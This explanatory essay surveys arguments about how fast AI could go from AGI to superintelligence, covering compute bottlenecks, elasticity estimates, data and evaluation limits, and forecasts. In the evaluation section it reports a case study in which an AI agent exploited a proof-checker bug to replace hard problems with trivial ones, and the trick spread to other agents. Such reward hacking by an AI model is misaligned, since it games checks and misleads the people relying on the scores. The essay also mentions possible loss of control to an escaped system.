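On OpenAI's chart, pretraining loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Don't Worry About the Vase concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from post-training and the move to reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. For example, according to Lorica, GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

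The industry as a whole shows a similar pattern. Epoch AI found that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, at about the time that companies turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. A separate Epoch AI analysis found that reasoning models brought a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. For those years, at least, developers could bypass pretraining.

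Post-training takes time too. A model can learn from an attempt at a task only after the attempt is over, and Epoch AI expects research cycles to slow down as reinforcement learning moves to longer runs. How much post-training can improve a model may also depend on pretraining. In Raschka's account, pretraining gives a model its knowledge and post-training lets the model use it. If that is right, developers who stopped pretraining would eventually have little unused knowledge left to draw on. But OpenAI kept improving its models mainly by post-training for almost three years, longer than any of the explosions in Davidson's table.

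The same route undermines attempts to slow AI down on purpose. Pachocki has suggested that companies agree not to go below certain levels of loss until they can understand and monitor their models better. In response, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, but stressed that loss does not measure the reinforcement-learning stage. According to Lorica's summary of Anthropic's concerns, such a limit would give companies a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning and time to look for better ways to train. Companies would have the same two options during a natural delay in pretraining.

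Some improvements need no training. Developers can write better prompts, connect a model to better tools, or store its weights in a more compact form so that it runs faster on the same chips. Forethought's version without retraining describes such gains, which take effect immediately. Davidson did not include them in the version with retraining, and he warns that large gains in running efficiency and post-training could allow a very fast takeoff without a new model. Nobody has shown that such gains could drive an explosion alone, but even if they can't, they could still make the wait between training runs less of a pause.

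Continual learning could let an AGI improve between training runs. Today's models retain little from their work because their weights stay fixed. One way to change this is to let a model read a very long record of its past work each time it acts. The amount of text that models can take in at once has grown about 30-fold a year, Epoch AI reports, and the best models are becoming much better at using it. Processing so much text is still slow and expensive. If hardware and algorithms made it cheap, an AGI could become more capable every day, and stronger systems would no longer appear only when a training run ends.

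### A paradigm that needs little training

All of this assumes that superintelligence will come from large language models. In *Foom & Doom 1*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025) instead expects it to come from a learning algorithm that works more like the human brain. He cites the brain itself as evidence that such an algorithm exists. A single brain design, simple enough for the genome to specify, enabled people to invent farming, science and computers without being redesigned for each task.

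Byrnes guesses that this algorithm could reach human level from scratch on roughly one gaming graphics card, with a thousandth of the computation that developers used for language models in 2022. He expects that researchers would in practice use about ten data-centre chips, and that training from scratch to adult human ability would take perhaps two weeks. He assumes that training would be at least 100 times faster than a human upbringing. A factor of exactly 100 would shorten 20 years to ten weeks, so two weeks requires a factor of about 500. He also argues that nobody would accept a year-long run if they could spend a few months speeding up the algorithm and finish sooner.

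Byrnes also expects research to be quick. Once the new approach does anything impressive, superintelligence might be only 0 to 30 person-years of work away, and the whole transition could take between zero and two years. A single run might even pass both thresholds within a week. He cannot think of a bottleneck that would let the new AI become impressive but then hold it back from superintelligence despite hundreds of person-years of experiments, and he challenges those who expect a gradual takeoff to name one.

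The first commenter on the essay argued that early versions of the new approach would be much less efficient than the brain, perhaps needing a thousand times as much computation, and that researchers would need time to close the gap. Someone with a huge cluster would therefore build a system that automates much of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. Developers could also smooth the transition by combining these early versions with language models. The commenter added that game-playing programs took many years to pass through the human range in chess and Go. Even AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself, would need an estimated 30 to 300 times more computation to go from a skilled human level to far beyond the best players.

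The commenter has the stronger argument, because new technologies usually work badly and expensively before they work well. Byrnes's estimate of the computation rests on his own view of what the brain computes, and nobody has built the algorithm. He also expected language models to remain ordinary research tools, like programming software, which is hard to reconcile with METR's estimate that AI has probably caused most of a doubling in the pace of progress at Anthropic. But his scenario needs only one research group to succeed. The slow step is discovering the algorithm, which he thinks will probably take 5 to 25 years and comes before AGI. After that, tens of thousands of groups could afford to train a superintelligence, and a two-week training run would leave almost no time to find out which of them was doing so.

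## Whether fixed computing power would slow AI research

Before a company starts a large training run, its researchers test their ideas in many smaller ones. This testing uses most of the computing power. Cunningham and colleagues report an Epoch AI estimate that only about 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to final training runs. AI systems doing research could quickly produce many more ideas, but more chips require factories and data centres that take years to build. A shortage of computing power for testing ideas, called experiment compute, might therefore hold back a software intelligence explosion.

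In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson says he thinks such an explosion is plausible but calls limited computing power the best objection to it. According to this objection, researchers have to run experiments because nobody can work out from first principles which ideas will improve a neural network, and beyond some point even an unlimited number of AGIs could not get more out of the same chips. Ideas also become harder to find, so each advance needs more experiments than the last. Progress would first stop accelerating and then slow down.

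AI researchers also need chips to run on, and a chip running an AI researcher cannot run an experiment at the same time. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models for its own staff had grown 100-fold in six months, though it must have started very low.

### The production function

Economists use a production function to describe how much output a given combination of inputs yields. The debate about experiment compute mostly uses one with a constant elasticity of substitution:

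F = (aK^r + (1 − a)L^r)^(1/r).

Here K is experiment compute, L is the cognitive labour of humans and AIs, and F is the research effort they produce together. If K and L are both set to 1 today, F is also 1, and F = 5 means research at five times today's pace. The weight a, between 0 and 1, measures how much computing power matters relative to labour. The number r determines how easily one input can replace the other, which economists usually express as the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − r). If labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to computing power, a cost-minimising company will use σ% more computing power per worker. The inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements, like ovens and bakers, if it is below 1.

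Suppose that K stays at 1 while AI makes labour unlimited. If r is negative, L^r shrinks towards zero as L grows, and only the first term remains:

F → (a × 1)^(1/r) = a^(1/r).

With a = 0.5 and r = −0.4, the ceiling is 0.5^(−2.5), or about 5.7 times today's speed. Ten times today's labour would make research 2.4 times faster, and a thousand times the labour would make it 4.9 times faster. The next table gives the ceiling for other values of r, still with a = 0.5.

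| r | Elasticity of substitution | Highest possible speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 4 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 32 |
| −0.15 | 0.87 | 102 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | no limit |

The ceiling is extremely sensitive to the elasticity. Raising the elasticity from 0.71 to 0.83 lifts the ceiling from 5.7 to 32 times today's pace. Even the lower ceiling would not guarantee a long takeoff, because at that speed ten years' worth of software progress would take 21 months, or longer if ideas became harder to find.

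### Epoch AI's objection and Davidson's reply

Epoch AI raised this objection in a post that Davidson quotes. It knew of no good estimate of the elasticity for AI research, but argued that inputs are often complements elsewhere in the economy. It cited a 2014 study of American manufacturing that put the elasticity between labour and capital at 0.7. Epoch AI concluded that with such a value, a software explosion would end before efficiency had improved tenfold. Davidson could not reconstruct the tenfold figure, and a ceiling of 5.7 does not by itself imply it. The ceiling limits how fast software improves, but the total improvement also depends on how long the fast period lasts.

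Davidson first replies that factories are a poor guide. The studies typically cover cases in which the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, while an explosion would raise it by many factors of ten. They measure the effect of more workers, but AI researchers would also become smarter and think faster. Estimates over longer periods are closer to 1, perhaps because companies eventually reorganise production around the input that has become plentiful. Fast-thinking AGIs might do that in days or weeks. But to reorganise AI research, they would need to run experiments to learn which experiments they could safely skip or shrink.

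Davidson also finds the low ceilings implausible. If trillions of superintelligent researchers joined an AI company tomorrow, he would expect them to speed up its software progress more than tenfold, and probably more than thirtyfold. They could design better experiments, run them at a smaller scale, stop failing ones early and optimise every piece of code. He therefore thinks r most likely lies between −0.2 and 0. He accepts that a sceptic could disagree about what such researchers would achieve, and nobody can test this.

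He says the exact value of r within that range makes little difference until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. This understates the difference, because with a = 0.5 and a thousand times today's labour, research would go 32 times faster if r were 0 but only 10 times faster if r were −0.2.

He also argues that the supply of experiments would grow during an intelligence explosion even if the supply of chips did not. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. He adds that some routes to better AI, such as building better tools for existing models, may need few large experiments. Developers could choose whichever route made the best use of abundant labour, so a bottleneck would have to affect every route to slow research.

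Davidson defined a software explosion as a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute in less than a year without more chips, and he put the chance of one at 10–40%. He disputed Epoch AI's confidence, but he also thought an explosion on that scale would probably not happen, and he wondered whether the two sides disagreed about the conclusion.

### Evidence from four AI companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to replace the figure from manufacturing with one from AI. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for various years between 2014 and 2024, with one observation per company per year and 27 in all. A company that minimises its costs will follow the rule

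ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/p) + constant,

where H is the number of staff, w the wage and p the price of a unit of computing. The elasticity is therefore the slope of a line that relates computing power per employee to the relative price of labour.

Whitfill and Wu fitted this line in two ways and got opposite answers. In the first, K was the amount of computing power used for research. The elasticity was 2.58, which would make computing power and labour easy substitutes. In the second, they took K to be the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. This number falls as the models grow, unless research computing power grows equally fast. The elasticity was now −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without more of these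 large experiments.

The answers conflict because calculations became much cheaper relative to wages, while experiments close in size to the largest models became more expensive because those models grew so quickly. Over the same period, companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on computing. If researchers just need more calculations, companies were spending a larger share on something as it got cheaper, which means they were using it to replace other things. But if researchers need experiments near the size of the largest models, the share grew even though computing on that scale got more expensive, so companies must find it hard to replace.

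The data cannot settle whether fixed computing power would slow AI research. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they took a press report that OpenAI had spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024, and applied this ratio to every company and year. This assumes that the number of large experiments never changed, although they designed the second version to study that number. Epoch AI's later estimate for OpenAI in the same year implies a ratio of about nine to one in favour of research. An incorrect ratio would not matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did. Even if the estimates are taken at face value, their standard errors of 0.34 and 0.18 are larger than the gap between an elasticity that allows a 5.7-fold speed-up and one that allows a 32-fold speed-up.

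Measuring the elasticity would settle a great deal, if someone could do it. In Whitfill and Wu's model, if the inputs are complements, an explosion is possible only if ideas become easier to find as software improves. In that case human researchers alone would eventually cause an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. If the inputs are substitutes, an explosion is possible even if ideas become somewhat harder to find. But their definition of an explosion requires growth that keeps accelerating without limit, and superintelligence may need much less than that. A company that soon reached the limit on its research speed would still have done research several times faster than before.

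### Small experiments and large models

The disagreement now depends largely on whether researchers can learn what works in a huge model by testing small ones. Josephson calls this a key crux in the debate in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a guest post for Epoch AI. If small models are a good enough guide, AI researchers could run enormous numbers of tests that each use little computing power; otherwise, every promising idea needs a share of the largest computers.

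Davidson points out that the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run has fallen considerably over the past decade, because the largest training runs grew faster than the total stock of chips. If such experiments were a bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but it did not. With a fixed stock of chips, training runs would also stop growing, so the number of these experiments would at least stop falling.

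But the progress of that decade may have depended on the growth in computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite research finding that pretraining algorithms improved 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. The transformer, for example, brings larger gains in big training runs than in small ones, so a team limited to small experiments might have underrated it. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that a handful of such changes may account for much of the measured gain in efficiency. This would make it harder to keep improving software with fixed computing power. But the article also says that earlier studies underestimated how fast software improves, which makes an explosion look more likely.

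More efficient algorithms would not necessarily help. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, explain that a gain in efficiency reduces the computing power needed for experiments and for the final training run by the same proportion. If a useful experiment has to be, say, 1% as large as the final run, a company can run no more of them than before. More accurate extrapolation would help, because a company could run ten times as many experiments if each needed to be only a thousandth of the size of the final run instead of a hundredth. Researchers already predict some properties of large models from very small ones. Chan and colleagues, who include Davidson, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's chief scientist, call the evidence on compute bottlenecks mixed and ask for more data.

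AI companies could supply better evidence. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the earlier results inconclusive and suggest giving research teams random amounts of labour and computing power, then comparing their progress. This would be expensive, but companies could save money by varying the amount of AI labour instead of human labour. The cheapest option is to ask research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.

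### Whether research would keep accelerating

The production function shows how much faster research becomes when labour increases. Whether the pace keeps rising depends on how quickly ideas become harder to find. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate this in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) with an imaginary AGI that writes one research paper a month. After two papers, software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two AGIs.

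If the next doubling takes 6 papers and the one after that 18, the doublings take 2 months, then 3, then 4.5, and progress keeps slowing. If they take 3 papers and then 4.5, the doublings take 2 months, then 1.5, then about 1.1. If this pattern continued forever, there would be infinitely many doublings within 8 months. Progress neither speeds up nor slows down if each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the last, because there are also twice as many AGIs to write them.

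Let m be the number of times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Each doubling then takes 2^(1/m − 1) times as long as the one before, so progress accelerates if m is above 1. For computer vision, Eth and Davidson cite an estimate of 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Central estimates for other kinds of software were 0.8 for chess programs, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Progress can be fast for a while even if m is below 1. If m is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, software would improve about 30-fold in the first year.

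Chan and colleagues use newer estimates, which put m between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. They assume full automation, no other bottleneck, and an initial doubling time of 4.5 months. Each doubling then takes 24% less time than the last, and after about 17 months progress is ten times as fast as today. The estimates are uncertain enough that m could be below 1 in two of the three areas.

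These figures leave out the computing power needed for experiments. When the elasticity of substitution between computing power (K) and labour (L) is exactly 1, the production function is K^a × L^(1 − a), and including computing power multiplies the returns, m, by labour's weight, 1 − a. According to a summary of *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill put the weight of computing power at about two thirds. Labour's weight is then about one third, which cuts m threefold, to below 1, so an explosion no longer follows.

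AI researchers' guesses give computing power much less weight. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) reports that researchers interviewed for AI 2027 estimated they would progress 40% more slowly with a tenth of the computing power. This implies a weight of 0.22, since 0.1^0.22 is about 0.6. An m of 1.4, roughly the average of the estimates Chan and colleagues use, would fall to about 1.1 with this weight and to about 0.5 with Ho and Whitfill's. Progress would barely accelerate in the first case and would slow down in the second.

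The weight also changes the ceiling. With r = −0.4, a weight of two thirds lowers the ceiling from 5.7 to 2.8. At the same r, the interview answer fits a weight of about 0.15, which raises the ceiling to about 115. Guesses about a tenfold cut that nobody has tried are weak evidence, but spending shares are reliable only if companies divide their budgets well.

Other errors could go either way. The historical estimates of m come from years in which computing power grew rapidly, so some of the progress they attribute to researchers may have come from having more chips. But the standard model also treats better software as a way to run more AI researchers of the same quality. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) calls the result a "labour explosion" and something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making themselves smarter. Smarter AI researchers would shorten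 the takeoff most if better judgment could replace experiments.

### Forethought's estimate of the speed

Forethought's August 2025 paper combined these uncertainties in a simulation. It begins with AI that can replace each human researcher at a company with 30 equally able AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, which makes 900 times the labour. From that point the stock of chips stays fixed. The simulation draws three numbers at random from ranges that the authors consider plausible:

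- Software progress immediately becomes 2 to 32 times faster, with a median of 8.
- The returns to research, adjusted for computing power and for AI becoming smarter, lie between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2.
- Software can become between a million and 10 quadrillion times more efficient before it reaches its limits.

Forethought estimates a probability of about 60% that more than three years of AI progress would happen in less than one year, and about 20% that more than ten years of progress would. The probabilities of the same amounts of progress in four months or less are about 40% and 10%. Forethought assumes that software has recently contributed only half of all progress, so matching three years of total progress through software alone would require six years of software progress at the recent rate. GPT-2 and ChatGPT were three years apart, as were ChatGPT's first model and o3.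 Forethought thinks a similar jump from a system that already matched top experts in AI research would produce AI that was significantly superhuman in many broad fields.

The simulation assumes an elasticity of 1, so it doesn't have the ceiling that worries Epoch AI. This matters less at first than later. With a = 0.5 and the elasticity from manufacturing, 900 times the labour would make research 4.8 times faster, which is within Forethought's range for the first jump. But after that, more labour could add very little, and ideas would still become harder to find. Someone who accepts the manufacturing figure should therefore expect a sudden acceleration followed by a slowdown, and should put the probability of ten years of progress in one year much lower than 20%.

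Forethought also assumes that the company never pauses to understand new systems, check their safety or assess legal risks. Its percentages therefore describe a takeoff in which nobody tries to use the time to correct course. The simulation also leaves out growth in the number of chips, which would shorten the takeoff because a larger K in the production function raises the ceiling in proportion. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI computing power grows about 3.3-fold a year, so the stock of chips would not stay fixed for long in a takeoff that lasted several years.

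### Current forecasts

In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, two researchers disagree mainly about whether fixed computing power would slow AI research. Ege Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, doubts that AI could improve itself by many factors of ten with a fixed pool of computing power and a roughly fixed amount of real data. He thinks there is too little evidence for much confidence in something like ten years of progress in six months. Daniel Kokotajlo, of the AI Futures Project, which published AI 2027, expects automating AI research to speed it up a great deal. He thinks AI's current weaknesses, such as its need for large amounts of data, would then disappear relatively quickly.

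Dwarkesh Patel, who hosted the discussion on his podcast, has moved towards Kokotajlo's view. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he argues that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics AI already excels at, because it needs little new theory and researchers can measure whether a new method makes training more efficient. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he adds that automated research could make as much progress in one year as was made between GPT-3 and GPT-6. Running the experiments would still require chips, even if the results are easy to measure. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined OpenAI's board, gives the shortest forecast, in his interview with Patel, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026).

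Most of these people forecast dates rather than the length of the takeoff, so the last column is partly inferred. In that column, the full automation of AI research is a rough stand-in for AGI.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Time between AGI and superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | More than 50% for an explosion that yields AI better than any human expert before 2029; automated AI research slightly more likely than not in 2027 | Probably months, since he also expects superintelligence in 2027 |
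| Erdil | About 20% for the same explosion; median of 2040 for full automation | Not given |
| Patel | AI equal to the best AI researchers within a couple of years, and to the best experts in every field by 2030 | About one to three years |
| Christiano | One in three for superintelligence that could overthrow the government within a year, if nobody slows down | Less than a year in that case |
| Forethought | About 60% for more than three years of progress in less than one | Probably a few months to a few years |
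| Chan and colleagues | Progress ten times as fast about 17 months after full automation, if nothing else slows it | Not given |

Expected timelines have shortened considerably. In August 2025, AI experts in a METR study gave a 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) gave an 8% chance. By METR's estimate, Anthropic's pace has since roughly doubled. Erdil's views have also changed. An earlier interview with him and Tamay Besiroglu on the Dwarkesh Podcast began with their view that AGI was three decades away, whereas 2040 is 14 years away.

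Erdil's 20% covers only the years before 2029, so it does not imply an 80% chance of a slow takeoff. In much of the remaining 80%, AI research is not yet fully automated by 2029. An explosion could still follow later, when companies would probably have far more chips for experiments than they do now.

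## Other slow steps: data, evaluation and physical experiments

An AI company with short training runs and plenty of chips would still need examples or practice tasks for its models to learn from, a way to tell better answers from worse ones and, in some subjects, results from physical experiments. Any of these could become the slowest step, but they would lengthen the takeoff period only if they were still scarce after AGI arrived.

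### Data above human level

Language models have learned mostly from human-written text, and Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that high-quality text will run out later this decade. AI companies now spend billions of dollars a year on outside data, such as expert demonstrations and practice environments for reinforcement learning, according to *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, a July 2026 article from the AI news site Transformer.

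Experts are scarce too. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds such environments, told Transformer that training models to resist hidden malicious instructions takes people who are very good at attacking models, and that the supply of such people is limited. Tom Reed, formerly of the research organisation GovAI, adds that AI researchers have never written down much of what they know, such as how to judge which experiments are promising, so even a very efficient learner would have no data to learn it from. Reed expects that if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated the job, collecting the recordings would take months and the first attempt to use them would fail. He expects many such frictions to add several years to a takeoff.

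AI can also produce training data. This works well where a computer can check the answers, because developers can keep only the correct ones. Where answers are harder to check, sceptics argue that models don't understand the real world well enough to generate realistic data about it, and need realistic data to understand it better. Models that train repeatedly on their own unfiltered output can also get worse. But Genewein and colleagues point out that a model can often improve on its usual answer by spending longer on a problem, and developers can then train the next model on the improved answers. The game-playing program AlphaZero taught itself in a similar way and mastered chess in four hours.

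In Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (September 2026), Tom Davidson replies to the sceptics, starting with the quantity of data. Forecasts of a software intelligence explosion extrapolate past software progress, which means getting the same abilities from less computing power and less data. That kind of progress doesn't need a growing supply of data, and researchers can use the same data in every experiment.

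Davidson takes the quality of data more seriously. Much of the apparent progress in algorithms may have come from better data, which companies obtained by drawing on human skill. OpenAI reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models for training. Above human level, AI would have nobody to copy and would have to construct better examples than any it had seen. Davidson accepts that this is harder, but he argues that it would slow every later step by about the same proportion. If each step took 50% longer, three successive improvements that would have taken 8, 6 and 4.5 months would take 12, 9 and 6.75, and progress would still accelerate. If the pattern continued forever, the total time would rise from 32 months to 48.

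He also expects AI to face what he calls a "paradigm tax". Today's models learned about the transformer architecture from millions of posts, tutorials and programs written by people. When AI invents a replacement, no such material will exist, and an AI that matched human researchers on the old technique might fall behind them on the new one. A few AI-written papers would not be enough, because models need many more examples than people do. AI could write the tutorials and sample programs itself, but this would take time and computing power until developers found ways for models to learn from fewer examples.

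Davidson would be surprised if all this more than doubled the length of the explosion. This is a judgment rather than a calculation, and it depends on each improvement being slowed by roughly the same factor. If the first improvement in the example took 1.5 times as long as it otherwise would, the second twice as long and the third 2.7 times as long, each would take 12 months and progress would not accelerate. Some evidence supports Davidson's view, since data quality has been approaching the level of human experts in areas such as coding, where AI has kept improving quickly.

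He concedes that a shortage of data could significantly delay the automation of AI research, but this delay would come before the takeoff. Reed's point about unwritten knowledge applies most clearly to this earlier stage.

### Judging a system that surpasses its judges

Training also needs a signal that shows which of two outputs is better. People can often provide that signal while they know more than the model, but once it surpasses them, they may not be able to tell an excellent answer from a persuasive but wrong one. Genewein and colleagues call this the evaluation problem, and warn that recursive improvement may stall or degenerate unless feedback can keep up with the systems being judged.

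A capable system may find and exploit errors in automated scoring. Genewein and colleagues describe a case study in which a group of AI agents tried to prove increasingly hard conjectures for a simulated mathematics conference. One agent discovered a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly. Several other agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they could not punish the cheats.

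The best reply is that checking an answer is often easier than finding it. A sound proof checker can verify a proof that no human could have written. AIs could also compete against one another or set one another problems, and developers could judge them by open-ended goals such as scientific progress. Genewein and colleagues consider these approaches promising but incomplete. Contests and problems may not measure general intelligence, and scientific progress gives feedback too rarely for fast training.

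A lack of feedback probably wouldn't stop AI from improving training efficiency, because the gains are easy to measure. But *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, by the Oxford researcher Toby Ord, points out that performance may plateau on tasks where a computer can't check the results. An AI company could then make enormous gains in efficiency without producing a system that surpassed people at everything.

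A poor signal might not slow developers down, because they might not notice that higher scores no longer meant better work. They might also use equally poor tests to decide whether the system was safe. Poor evaluation could therefore make danger harder to recognise without giving people more time to respond.

### Practice outside the data centre

*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) combines the worries about data and evaluation. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Reed expects AI researchers working inside a data centre to produce systems with ever higher test scores, but not general superintelligence.

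Reed starts from the claim that AIs, like people, become good at what they practise. For most jobs, the available text describes the work but doesn't record someone doing it. Programming is an exception, because the text of a program is the work itself. Reading a great deal about the board game Dominion can teach a model to write convincing advice, but not to win. Even in programming, tests can mislead. Reed reports that human maintainers would reject almost half of the submissions that automated graders accept on SWE-bench, a test of software repair. He doubts that simulations could make up for the missing data, since their designers couldn't tell whether the simulations were accurate. Some information, such as what customers will buy, doesn't exist until people make their choices.

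Forethought replies by distinguishing a trained model from the algorithm that trained it. AlphaZero's learning algorithm can master both chess and Go, even though a network trained on chess can't play Go. An AI company could develop an efficient learning algorithm on mathematics and coding, then test it on video games, accounting software and old government computer systems. If it learned all of these quickly, it would probably learn real jobs quickly too. Collecting data on those jobs need not take long, because 1,000 people recording their work for four months would provide more than 300 years of experience.

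Reed anticipates this reply and doubts that researchers in a data centre could recognise the best learning algorithm without a varied set of real problems. Davidson's proposed tests partly address this doubt, but the algorithm doesn't exist yet. Davidson isn't sure that training from scratch will ever need as little data as people do, though he expects that some other method, such as learning from a long record of past work, would make up the difference.

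If superintelligence means surpassing people in virtually every domain, the need for practice could lengthen the takeoff considerably. Progress would also be easier to see if it depended on putting AI to work across the economy. But people could lose control before AI had mastered every job. A system far better than people at programming, AI research and hacking might be impossible to stop even if it had never run a company. It would be unwise to rely on Reed's more optimistic expectation that the plans of an escaped "superintelligence" would fail in practice, as his own elaborate plans do when he plays the board game Twilight Imperium.

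### New concepts and physical experiments

Alexander Lerchner, one of Genewein's co-authors, has proposed a deeper limit, which he calls an "abstraction barrier". Models learn from concepts that people have already formed, such as force and causality. They may be able to combine these concepts very quickly but not form new ones from raw observations. Genewein and colleagues think it highly improbable that a modern model could reason its way to general relativity if it had trained on just as much text, but only on science from before Newton.

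This thought experiment doesn't separate an inability to form concepts from a lack of evidence. Luuk (2026) points out in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* that Archimedes didn't discover relativity either. That was probably because he lacked the necessary mathematics and observations. AI has since solved famous open problems in mathematics, which shows that it can go well beyond what people have worked out. But people had posed those problems, so the solutions don't settle whether AI can invent a new field.

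If the barrier is real, AI might have to learn more directly from the physical world and test its new concepts there. Chemical reactions and biological processes take time however fast an AI can compute, so AI might improve only at the pace of experimental science. Genewein and colleagues add that large groups of AGIs might still become superintelligent together even if no single system could cross the barrier.

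Luuk, who works at the drug company Pfizer, argues that intelligence helps discovery most when there are many plausible hypotheses and nearly all are wrong, but that in physical subjects reasoning alone often can't show which one is right, so even a superintelligence has to wait for experiments. In Luuk's view, greater uncertainty makes a superintelligence's intelligence more valuable but also makes it more dependent on slow tests.

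Luuk explores this with a simulation in which an agent tests one hypothesis at a time. With probability β it picks the best one available, and otherwise it picks at random. If a share r of the hypotheses would bring progress, the chance that a test succeeds is

π = β + (1 − β)r.

An ordinary researcher has a β of 0.1 and a superintelligence has a β of 0.9. As good hypotheses become rarer, the superintelligence's advantage approaches but can't exceed 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9. The table gives average completion times over 100 runs. One unit is the time a fast test takes, and a slow test takes 100 units. "Duds" are hypotheses that can never lead to progress.

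| Scenario | Ordinary researcher | Superintelligence | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast tests, most knowledge already available, no duds | 22.0 | 12.2 | 1.8 |
| The same, with three duds for every real hypothesis | 97.8 | 13.1 | 7.5 |
| Fast tests, little knowledge available, nine duds for every real hypothesis | 90.3 | 10.5 | 8.6 |
| Slow tests, little knowledge available, nine duds for every real hypothesis | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 |

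Adding duds raises the speed-up from 1.8 to 7.5 mainly because the ordinary researcher wastes more time. Both scenarios have fast tests, so they don't show that uncertainty makes tests slow. That part of the argument depends on Luuk's examples from science, such as clinical trials that last for years.

With slow tests, the superintelligence still finishes after about ten, while the ordinary researcher needs almost 90. If each test took a month, the superintelligence would finish in about ten months and the ordinary researcher in more than seven years. If each took a day, the superintelligence would need about ten days. The simulation can't show which test length is more realistic, because Luuk chose it in advance.

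The ninefold limit also follows from the two values of β. In the model, the agent can't invent a faster kind of test, learn about many hypotheses from one result or run experiments side by side. Luuk acknowledges these simplifications but replies that new instruments need testing too, and that running many long trials at once doesn't shorten any of them.

The main limitation of applying Luuk's argument to the time between AGI and superintelligence is that it starts from a superintelligence that already exists. It concerns how quickly such a system could develop new biotechnology, for example, and Luuk accepts that digital experiments can be much faster. Most AI research is digital, so physical experiments would slow the takeoff itself mainly if superintelligence required new kinds of chips, or if the abstraction barrier turned out to be real.

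### How short the feedback loop can get

Ord considers an intelligence explosion credible but thinks automated research probably won't cause one. Programming is only part of AI research, which also involves recognising important problems and inventing new architectures. In mid-2026, he thought AI had yet to show it could do these things. Progress might plateau even after full automation if further advances became too complex or ran into fundamental limits.

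*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* adds a mathematical reason to doubt the most extreme forecasts. Ord focuses on the "generation time", which is how long one cycle of the loop in which AI improves AI takes. This could be seconds for changes to the software around a model, months for better pretraining and decades for a new way of making chips. He expects the fastest loops to run out of improvements soon if the model stays the same, and he thinks it very unlikely that generation times can shrink to zero.

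If the loop has a minimum length, capability can't become infinite in a finite time, however much each loop adds, but it can still grow extremely fast. Suppose capability starts at 1 and each three-month loop adds the square of the current level. Over a year, capability would rise to 2, 6, 42 and then 1,806. A continuous model with the same rule would reach infinity after three months. Even with the minimum loop length, people in this example would have less than a year to correct course.

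Ord finds it plausible that each loop would instead add a roughly constant percentage. Growth would then become a fast exponential, as it would if every doubling needed a three-month training run, and finally level off. A lack of training data could set the limit, especially where knowledge is hard to put into words. Nobody knows whether that limit is below superintelligence or far above it.

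## How many copies a finished training run makes possible

On the day a training run ends, a company can use the chips that trained the model to run copies of it, possibly millions. The case against relying on slow training starts from the fact that the company can run these copies while it waits for its next model.

### From training chips to copies

Let C be the total number of operations in the training run and T its length in seconds. The chips then perform C/T operations a second. A copy needs f operations for each token it reads or writes, and it handles r tokens a second. The number of copies that the training chips can run at once is therefore

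N = (C / T) ÷ (f × r).

Suppose that training an AGI takes 10^29 operations over 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. The chips then perform about 1.2 × 10^22 operations a second. If the model needs 10^13 operations per token and each copy handles 100 tokens a second, the chips can run about 12 million copies. But the model may have to reason at great length to do what a person does quickly. If it needs 100 times as many tokens to match a human, the same chips can do the work of only about 120,000 people.

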